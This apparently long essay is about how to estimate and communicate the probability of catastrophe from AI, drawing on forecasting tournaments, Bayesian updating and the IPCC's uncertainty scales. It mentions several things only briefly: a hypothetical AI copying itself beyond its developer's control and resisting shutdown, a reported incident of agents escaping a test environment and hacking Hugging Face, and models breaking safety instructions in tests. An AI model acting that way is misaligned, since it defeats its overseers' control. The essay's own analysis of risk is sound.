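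If every flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴.

| | 1 in 100,000 per flight | 1 in 100 per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 0.00135 | 1.35 |
| Chance of at least one loss | 0.13% | 74% |
| Chance of at least two losses | about 1 in 1.1 million | 39% |

Two Shuttle losses were over 400,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The flights were not identical, and NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle after Challenger, but no plausible correction for these differences would make the managers' estimate credible.

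The first 24 flights all came back safely. An observer who started with even odds between the two figures would have moved only to 44 to 56 against the engineers by the morning Challenger launched. A manager who took those 24 successes as proof of safety was making the same mistake as someone who takes a few quiet years as proof that AI is safe. Challenger then broke apart about a minute after launch, killing all seven people aboard, which settled most of the argument. People could study that loss and learn from it, but human extinction caused by AI would leave no one to do so. Anyone who wants to test an estimate of that risk therefore has to find smaller or earlier events that would show who is closer to the truth.

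### The existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, has done the most thorough work on this. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would have answers within a few years, and others ran to 2100. Participants worked alone and then in groups, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

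Nobody could score the long-range questions until 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. On these questions, though, participants can do well by guessing the prevailing opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published medians will anchor later forecasts, making them agree more closely without new evidence.

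The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so a quarter of them were at or below 0.25%. Hinton was therefore too quick to say that pretty much all experts agree on more than 1%, although he was talking about a takeover, not extinction.

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. This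 fits the second explanation, but it doesn't show that their forecasts for the distant future are wrong.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four questions on the subject, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But both groups had expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

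On the AI questions scored so far, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters. This weakens the advice Narayanan and Kapoor gave in their essay, before the scoring, that anyone who gave such estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters tend to beat specialists. But the sample is small, with four questions that all concern the same surge in AI capabilities, and they tested how fast AI would improve, not whether it would cause a disaster.

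The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Accuracy on these nearer questions therefore gives little help in deciding whose extinction forecasts to trust. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule predicting no change, which did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

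### Testing the same people on nearer questions

The obvious remedy for so few results is to ask more questions and score them sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasts of milestones, where a forecaster's skill on past questions carries over to new ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts.

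Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked against milestones. The panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

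A record like that is a reason to take seriously those leaders' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which also depend on whether people can control such systems. Someone whose estimate was low because they expected slow progress should now raise it, but these results give no reason to do so to someone who expected fast progress and easy control.

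In later surveys, the panel forecast harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives very roughly a 16% to 18% chance of one by 2031, a forecast that people will be able to check.

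The experts' median estimate was a 2% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimate was 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Extinction would be a small part of these figures, so even the 5% is well below the estimates several AI leaders give in public.

The institute now asks AI models as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that takes the median of four leading models. In September it put an AI-caused catastrophe of the same size at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. (The announcement also describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within a few decades, though he specified neither extinction nor a date.)

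One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, but this is limited evidence for trusting models' estimates of long-term risk. The benchmark tests forecasts that resolve soon, and among the human participants, accuracy on such forecasts was not linked to any view of long-term risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that AI forecasters, like human ones, have kept underestimating AI progress.

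Alexander also describes a way around the problem that history happens only once. The institute's researchers are having models forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like to see how often each outcome occurs. If a model is bad at judging what a policy would change in a game, there is little reason to trust its judgments about real policies. Success in the game would be encouraging, but the skill might not carry over to the real world.

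Agreement among models is weak evidence too. Kauk put the survey question on extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' answers are far from independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, in which estimates like Hinton's appear repeatedly.

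### Stating warning signs in advance

The 10% and 1% forecasters may disagree about what will happen well before any catastrophe. If they state those predictions beforehand, others can check them against what happens. For example, both could estimate the chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself outside its developer's control and keep running for a month despite efforts to stop it. The numbers here are invented.

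| | 10% forecaster | 1% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the warning sign | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of extinction if it appears | 14% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction if it does not | 4% | about 0.5% |

Each column has to be consistent with the forecaster's overall estimate. For the first forecaster, 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10%, and the same calculation gives about 1% for the second. If the sign appears, an observer who began with even odds between the two should favor the 10% forecaster by 92 to 8, because that forecaster thought the sign twelve times as likely. If 2030 passes without the sign, the odds move to 30 to 70. When the forecasters had stated no signs, ten years without a catastrophe moved the odds only to 48 to 52.

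If the sign appears, the forecasters' estimates will also move closer together, to 14% and 10%, resolving most of their disagreement. The test shows who better understood whether AI systems would escape, but it provides much less evidence about whether an escape would lead to extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people in two camps. The concerned camp put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical camp put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Such a search is useful even before any answer comes in, because if people can't name any observation that would change their estimate, others have reason to give it less weight.

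It is hard to write a warning sign that is both easy to check and strong evidence of danger. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too watered down to matter for policy. Exam scores are easy to check but are weak evidence of danger. An AI escaping human control would be much stronger evidence, but people could argue for months about whether it had happened. The example above therefore specifies that the AI keeps running for a month despite efforts to stop it.

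It also matters that people name the signs in advance. 字母榜 reports that in October Hinton pointed to an incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He said that people had dismissed such things as fantasy only a few years earlier, yet he gave the same 10% to 20% as before. Perhaps he had expected such incidents all along and so had no reason to change his estimate, but without an earlier statement of what he expected, nobody else can tell whether he should have raised it.

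### Breaking the estimate into parts

A forecaster can also divide the estimate into steps. Suppose a researcher estimates a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it then pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a 45% chance that this leads to extinction. The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 11%. A colleague who agrees on the 60% but puts the later steps at 10% and 20% gets 1.2%. To resolve their disagreement, they need evidence about alignment, some of which can come from experiments on existing models. Faster progress on benchmarks won't help, since they already agree on the first step.

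The second and third numbers must assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% has to be the chance that superintelligence is misaligned in a world that built it within ten years, perhaps in a hurry, rather than in an average future. People who forget this tend to multiply numbers that are too small. It is also easy to leave out a route to extinction, such as one caused by systems well short of superintelligence, which makes the total too low however carefully someone estimates the rest.

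Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the researcher's three numbers is 1.5 times the true value, the true risk is about 3%. If each true value is instead 1.5 times the researcher's number, the risk is 36%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, so some guesswork remains however many steps a forecaster divides the problem into.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%* shows how much a mistake in method can change an estimate. The writer had built an estimate from 11 separate claims and then adjusted it for other considerations. A year later, the writer concluded that the adjustment had been completely wrong and had lowered the result more than tenfold. The new figures were 42.22% from the claims alone and 17.42% with the other considerations included. Most of the increase came from correcting the method, and only a modest part came from new evidence about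 AI. Two decimal places are far too precise for a number that had just moved that far. But the writer found the error because the steps were written down, and other people could have found it the same way.

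## Confidence in the evidence, and the IPCC's two scales

A figure like 17.42% could come from an afternoon's thought or from ten years of research, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. When Hinton calls his own estimate a wild guess, he tells them informally how well supported it is. Climate scientists have a standard way to do this. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors one scale for confidence in a finding and another for its likelihood, with rules on when to use each.

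### Grading evidence and agreement

An author team grades the support for a finding in two ways. Evidence is "limited", "medium" or "robust", depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement across the scientific community, not just among the people writing the chapter, is "low", "medium" or "high". Evidence is usually strongest when several independent lines of research lead to the same conclusion. Five studies with consistent results can still leave most scientists unconvinced if they all use the same flawed dataset.

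The team then combines the two grades into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for medium evidence and high agreement, although confidence should rise as either grade improves. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two grades and gives no confidence level. It should present findings with low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why.

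Confidence in this sense is not a probability, although it was in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, where "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's methods and recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC switched to a purely verbal scale in response, according to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. The Council's objection would apply to most public p(doom) figures, because the people who give them rarely define the outcome.

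Authors must also write a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and explains how they graded it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the group discussion. A frontier developer could easily collect private estimates in the same way from everyone working on a risk report before they meet, and publish the spread along with the final rating.

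### The likelihood scale

If the evidence allows authors to estimate a probability, they can express it with one of seven terms.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 5% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues allow for fuzzy boundaries, and they prefer an explicit range such as 90–95% when authors know enough to give one. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

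The likelihood scale is too coarse for catastrophic AI risk. It would call both Amodei's 25% and an 11% chance of human extinction "unlikely", and both a 1 in 150 chance and a 1 in 100 million chance "exceptionally unlikely". That last difference could matter for decisions about extinction, even though it affects few decisions about rainfall. A developer that wanted calibrated language would therefore need more terms for small probabilities, or plain numbers. How differently ordinary readers interpret the IPCC's words is a separate problem.

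### When authors may give a probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six states of knowledge and say what authors may report in each. An earlier version of the guidance called a similar list a hierarchy. The 2010 version dropped that word because the right level of precision depends on the subject, but the list is still convenient to think of as a ladder. The examples below use invented figures for a melting ice sheet.

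| What authors know | What they report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The process is ambiguous or poorly understood | Evidence and agreement, the main factors and the key indicators, but no confidence level | Snowfall adds ice and warmth melts it, and nobody can tell which will dominate |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible | The ice sheet will shrink |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, including confidence in any critical assumptions | It will add tens of centimeters to sea level |
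| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | It will add 10 to 40 centimeters |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high | There is a 20% chance that it adds more than 30 centimeters |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, again with high or very high confidence | A curve gives the chance of every possible rise |

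IPCC authors should have high confidence in a finding before they state its likelihood, so they don't have to state the confidence separately. They sometimes give a likelihood with only medium confidence, but then they say so.

Strict rules about evidence can lead authors to leave out the worst possibilities. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, says that the 2007 assessment left out an estimate of how fast the polar ice sheets might break up. The IPCC authors noted the omission, but city planners designing levees need to know the high end of sea-level rise as well as the middle. Because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, the 2010 guidance encourages authors to cover such unlikely but severe outcomes, with numbers where possible and otherwise in words. Authors should therefore still describe a grave danger, even though the requirement for high confidence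 limits how they can describe it.

The IPCC used the same guidance for its Sixth Assessment. Work on the Seventh is under way, and *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), prepared for an IPCC workshop in February, still cites the 2010 document as the basis for confidence statements. Some researchers want the guidance updated. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance, argue that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgment that nobody else could replicate. They propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and combine studies by a method fixed in advance.

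### What happens when authors use the scales

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) tested whether experts working on the Sixth Assessment read the scales as intended. In 2018, 346 of these experts followed the survey link, though many skipped questions. They saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high or medium confidence, and wrote down the range of probabilities they thought each phrase meant.

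| Phrase | Answers that fell inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test was strict. It counted 60–80% as a wrong answer for "likely", although the official boundaries are supposed to be fuzzy. But the respondents were the people writing the reports, and even the survey's text misstates two ranges, giving 0–10% for "exceptionally unlikely" and 66–100% for "very likely".

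The experts' mistakes also followed a pattern. When a phrase came with medium confidence, they gave wider ranges that were closer to 50%. They treated weak evidence as a reason to change the probability, which the two separate scales were meant to prevent.

Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. One expert complained of being "shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines" when assessing findings about human choices and values. Loss of control over AI depends on engineering and on the choices of companies and governments, so people who assess that risk should expect similar trouble.

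Careful authors can also produce statements that seem to conflict. In its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC estimated how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It said that warming was "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance, so the first statement implies at most a 34% chance of warming above 6°C. That implication should have high confidence too, since it follows from a high-confidence statement. The same outcome, warming above 6°C, therefore seems to have both high and medium confidence.

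Kause and colleagues cite work by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2018) that suggests a solution. It assigns confidence to a probability range rather than to the outcome itself, with more confidence in wider ranges. For example, authors can have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is below 10% and high confidence that it is below about a third. A developer could use the same form. With invented figures, it might write that it has high confidence that the chance of losing control of its present models is below 1%, and medium confidence that it is below 0.01%. Readers could then see how much of the reassurance depends on the weaker evidence.

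### What an IPCC likelihood measures

It is also unclear what kind of probability the IPCC's terms express. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces several of them to the underlying studies. Some come from classical statistics, where a 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of repeated uses. Others come from Bayesian statistics, where a 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the evidence and an initial assumption. The IPCC sometimes combines the two. To estimate how much humans had warmed the planet by the 2010s, it took a Bayesian range of 0.89–1.17°C, a classical range of 0.92–1.30°C and a third study's range of 0.94–1.22°C, and reported a "likely" range of 0.8–1.3°C.

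Dethier concludes that the IPCC's likelihoods are scores for how well a claim fits the evidence by the best method available, not frequencies or degrees of belief. This "thin" reading lets the IPCC summarize a varied literature, but Dethier warns against using the scores directly in a decision as if they were the true odds.

Figures like Hinton's have the opposite problem. They are plainly degrees of belief, so a person who trusted them could use them directly in a decision, but no comparable studies support them. If a developer described its staff's guesses in the IPCC's vocabulary, readers could easily assume that it also had similar evidence.

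Governments can also use a fixed vocabulary as a bargaining tool. They approve the summaries of IPCC reports sentence by sentence, and at the 2021 session Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally" and complained that "dominant" was not a calibrated term. *Uncertainty* describes such objections as a way to slow the proceedings and cast doubt on statements that are hard to quantify. Germany wanted stronger wording, and asked why the authors had called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact. The authors explained that natural variation could temporarily hide the trend. Governments can still object when the words are defined, but they have to say exactly what they think is wrong.

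### Where loss of control belongs on the ladder

The evidence for any particular probability that humanity will lose control of AI within ten years is limited, since this has never happened and nobody has a tested theory of when it would. Agreement is also low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned camp's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was about 170 times the skeptical camp's.

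The probability of loss of control belongs at the lowest level because methods for estimating it are still being researched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to loss-of-control risk assessment. Under the IPCC's rules, authors could not call loss of control "unlikely" or "likely", or assign it a confidence level.

Forecasting tournaments already provide a range, or even a whole distribution. The IPCC accepts a formal survey of expert views as a basis for such estimates, but only if confidence in the result is high or very high. A tournament measures precisely what experts believe, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs match the actual risk.

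Related claims can go higher on the ladder. These grades are a judgment, and other people could reasonably choose slightly different ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What authors could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests | Robust | High | State it as a fact |
| Today's models cannot cause humanity to lose control | Medium | Medium | Give it medium confidence |
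| More autonomy, without better methods of control, raises the risk | Medium | Medium | Give the direction with medium confidence, but no size |
| Humanity will lose control of AI within ten years | Limited | Low | Report the grades and the factors that matter |

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to judge a cause and its effect separately. An assessment could include one confidence level for Christiano's warning that people will lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and another for the claim that somebody will build it soon. A critic could then reject the forecast of fast progress and still take the warning about control seriously.

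Even at the lowest level, authors have to explain the factors that govern the outcome and the indicators to watch. For loss of control, they would need to name warning signs and describe how capable and autonomous the systems are, how well people can detect and correct misbehavior, and how fast companies deploy new models before testing them. Readers would learn more from this than from the word "low".

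### What a company cannot copy from the IPCC

The IPCC can grade agreement because it has a scientific community to survey. Skea and colleagues count 664 authors and review editors for the Seventh Assessment. The Sixth Assessment drew on about 60,000 references. Its working group on cutting emissions received 22,000 comments from experts and another 32,000 from experts and governments, and authors must answer every comment. The IPCC publishes the comments and answers once governments have accepted the report.

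A frontier developer writes about its own models, partly from evidence that outsiders can't see. Its staff may all agree, but they share an employer, data and tests, so this is not what the IPCC means by "agreement". METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research is closer to the IPCC's practice, though one evaluator can't show how far a field agrees. The developer can publish a traceable account and grade its evidence. To assess agreement, it would have to rely on outside reviewers and publish their objections with its replies.

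The IPCC's process would be too slow for AI, since each report takes three or four years and Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. An international panel could sensibly assess the shared science of AI risk, and companies could apply its findings and vocabulary to their own models.

Two international assessments already cover AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the content. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, which would be low agreement in the IPCC's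 terms.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from a panel of 40 scientists and experts that the UN set up in 2025. People often compare the panel to the IPCC (United Nations University, 2025). The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Its executive summary says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Neither statement has a confidence level or a defined likelihood term. The summary does use "likely" when discussing what will drive the adoption of AI agents, but it doesn't say what probability the word stands for.

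The panel's statement about control methods is still useful because it identifies a specific gap that others can check. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus, so grades for evidence and agreement would suit it. The panel's first comprehensive report, which United Nations (2026) expects in 2027, would be a good place to introduce them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so he could help the two adopt the same terms. His double role also means the two reports won't be wholly independent, which will matter if they later agree.

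### Putting the doubt inside the probability

Under the IPCC's rules, people who must decide whether to support a treaty or a halt would not be given a probability of losing control of AI. The UN panel calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence may come too late to act on.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offered a different approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result holds only if the calculation is sound. The theory behind it could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. The true estimate has to include these possibilities. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

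P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a developer's safety argument puts the risk from a new model at 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the developer's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Refining the argument until it yields 1 in a billion would lower the total by only about 1%, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it. The developer would do better to pay outsiders to look for mistakes than to improve its calculation.

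Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, as an example of such a flaw. Its designers understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had predicted, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Doubts about an argument can multiply a tiny risk estimate a hundredfold, but the formula changes high estimates less and can also lower them. The researcher in the previous section multiplied the probabilities of three steps to get an 11% chance of extinction. If there is a 30% chance that this reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 2% in that case, the total is 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 8%.

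IPCC authors already do something similar by hand. Dethier describes a case in which two studies each gave a 90% probability to a range for the warming caused by greenhouse gases, which would normally make the range "very likely". The IPCC authors reported it as only "likely", to allow for sources of error that the studies had missed. If there were a one in four chance that the studies were flawed, and the range would then be right half the time, the formula would give 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, which is "likely". The experts in Kause and colleagues' survey moved their ranges toward 50% when confidence fell, perhaps for the same reason.

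But the formula needs two more numbers, both hard to estimate. The table shows how the total changes with them when the argument itself gives a probability of 1 in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

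The largest total is about 5,000 times the smallest. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer could choose inputs from the top left, and a campaigner could choose from the bottom right. Loss of control is on the lowest rung because evidence is lacking. The formula only moves that problem to two questions, which people can discuss separately if the speaker publishes all three numbers and not just the total.

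For people who have to act, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg have the better argument. A company that launches a model because it has no high-confidence estimate of the danger is in effect treating the danger as small. But a combined probability doesn't show how well supported it is, as the IPCC's separate scales do. Thousands of trials with one failure would also support an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, and that estimate would be much harder to overturn than one that comes almost entirely from a guess about whether an argument is flawed. A speaker can combine the two approaches by giving a probability that already allows for flaws in the argument, labeling it as a judgment, and grading the evidence and agreement next to it.

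### How far the estimate would move

A speaker can also say how much the estimate would change with more study, which is called its resilience. People who are unsure of a number often use a vague phrase such as "fairly unlikely" instead. Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020) that this loses information, and that it is better to give the best estimate and say how far another hour's or another year's work would probably shift it.

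If someone has tossed a coin ten thousand times and got heads about half the time, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. The chance is also 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, if every degree of bias toward heads or tails seems equally plausible. But only the first estimate is resilient to new evidence. If each coin then landed heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the well-tested coin would barely change, while the estimate for the bent coin would rise to 11/12, or about 92%.

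A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 10% might expect a year of alignment experiments to raise that to 30% or lower it to 5%. For these estimates to be consistent, the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present one. The chance of moving to 30% therefore has to be one in five, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Someone fairly sure that the research would raise their estimate should raise it now.

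This would make a figure like Hubinger's "over 10%" much more informative. Listeners could tell whether he expected next year's research to change his mind, and if so, which research. A government could also use this information when deciding which research to fund, because research is most valuable where it could move an estimate far enough to change a decision.

Resilience can't replace a grade for the evidence, however. An estimate may be resilient because much research supports it, or because no feasible research would change it. Someone might think that experiments on today's models reveal almost nothing about superintelligence, and so expect their 10% estimate of catastrophic risk to stay the same next year whatever the results. That estimate would be resilient even though the evidence behind it was limited.

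## How readers understand probability words and numbers

The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a chance of at most 10%. When psychologists asked people what the IPCC meant by it, the median answer was 33%. Readers may come away with a very different estimate from the speaker's, however carefully the speaker worked it out.

### What readers make of the IPCC's words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment with 223 volunteers, mostly students, at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. One sentence called it "very unlikely" that a system of ocean currents would undergo a large, abrupt change this century. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability that the IPCC's authors meant, and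 the lowest and highest probabilities they could have meant.

One group saw only the sentences. A second group also saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could return to it with a click. The third group saw the official range next to each word, and the fourth saw a narrower range. The table below combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading, word alone | Median reading, word plus range |
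|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding the range helped, but the median for "very unlikely" was still 17%, even though the sentence gave a maximum of 10%. Many readers evidently relied more on their own sense of the word than on the number beside it.

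Double negatives may have caused some of the confusion. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives would have given far too high a probability. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so double negatives can't be the whole explanation.

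Mistakes about extreme words also tend to pull the average toward 50%, because nobody can answer below 0% or above 100%. A few people who badly misread "very unlikely" will raise the average a lot, and nobody can be as far off in the other direction. But a few such answers affect a median much less, and the median here was 33%.

A nationally representative survey of Americans, published in 2012, found even less agreement with the IPCC. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21% of respondents' best estimates fell within the IPCC's range when they saw only words, 19% when they could also consult the table, and 30% when each sentence included the range. On average, respondents read "unlikely" as 44% and "likely" as 54%.

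Budescu and colleagues then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with 25 samples and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu's university, Fordham, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that matched the official meaning.

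| Phrase | Word, with a separate table | Word plus range |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would match the official meaning of "very unlikely" 10% of the time and that of "unlikely" 33% of the time. Readers who saw only the words did barely better than chance. Including the numerical range in the sentence roughly doubled agreement for the two most extreme phrases. It also made interpretations more similar across languages, which would help a company with a worldwide audience. Even so, about two-thirds of estimates for "very unlikely" fell outside the stated range.

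### Why a table of definitions does little

In the international study, people clicked on the link to the table of definitions only about one time in eight, so Wintle and colleagues compared other ways of presenting the same definitions. They randomly assigned 924 people, about half of them in Australia, to one of four formats and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
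|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

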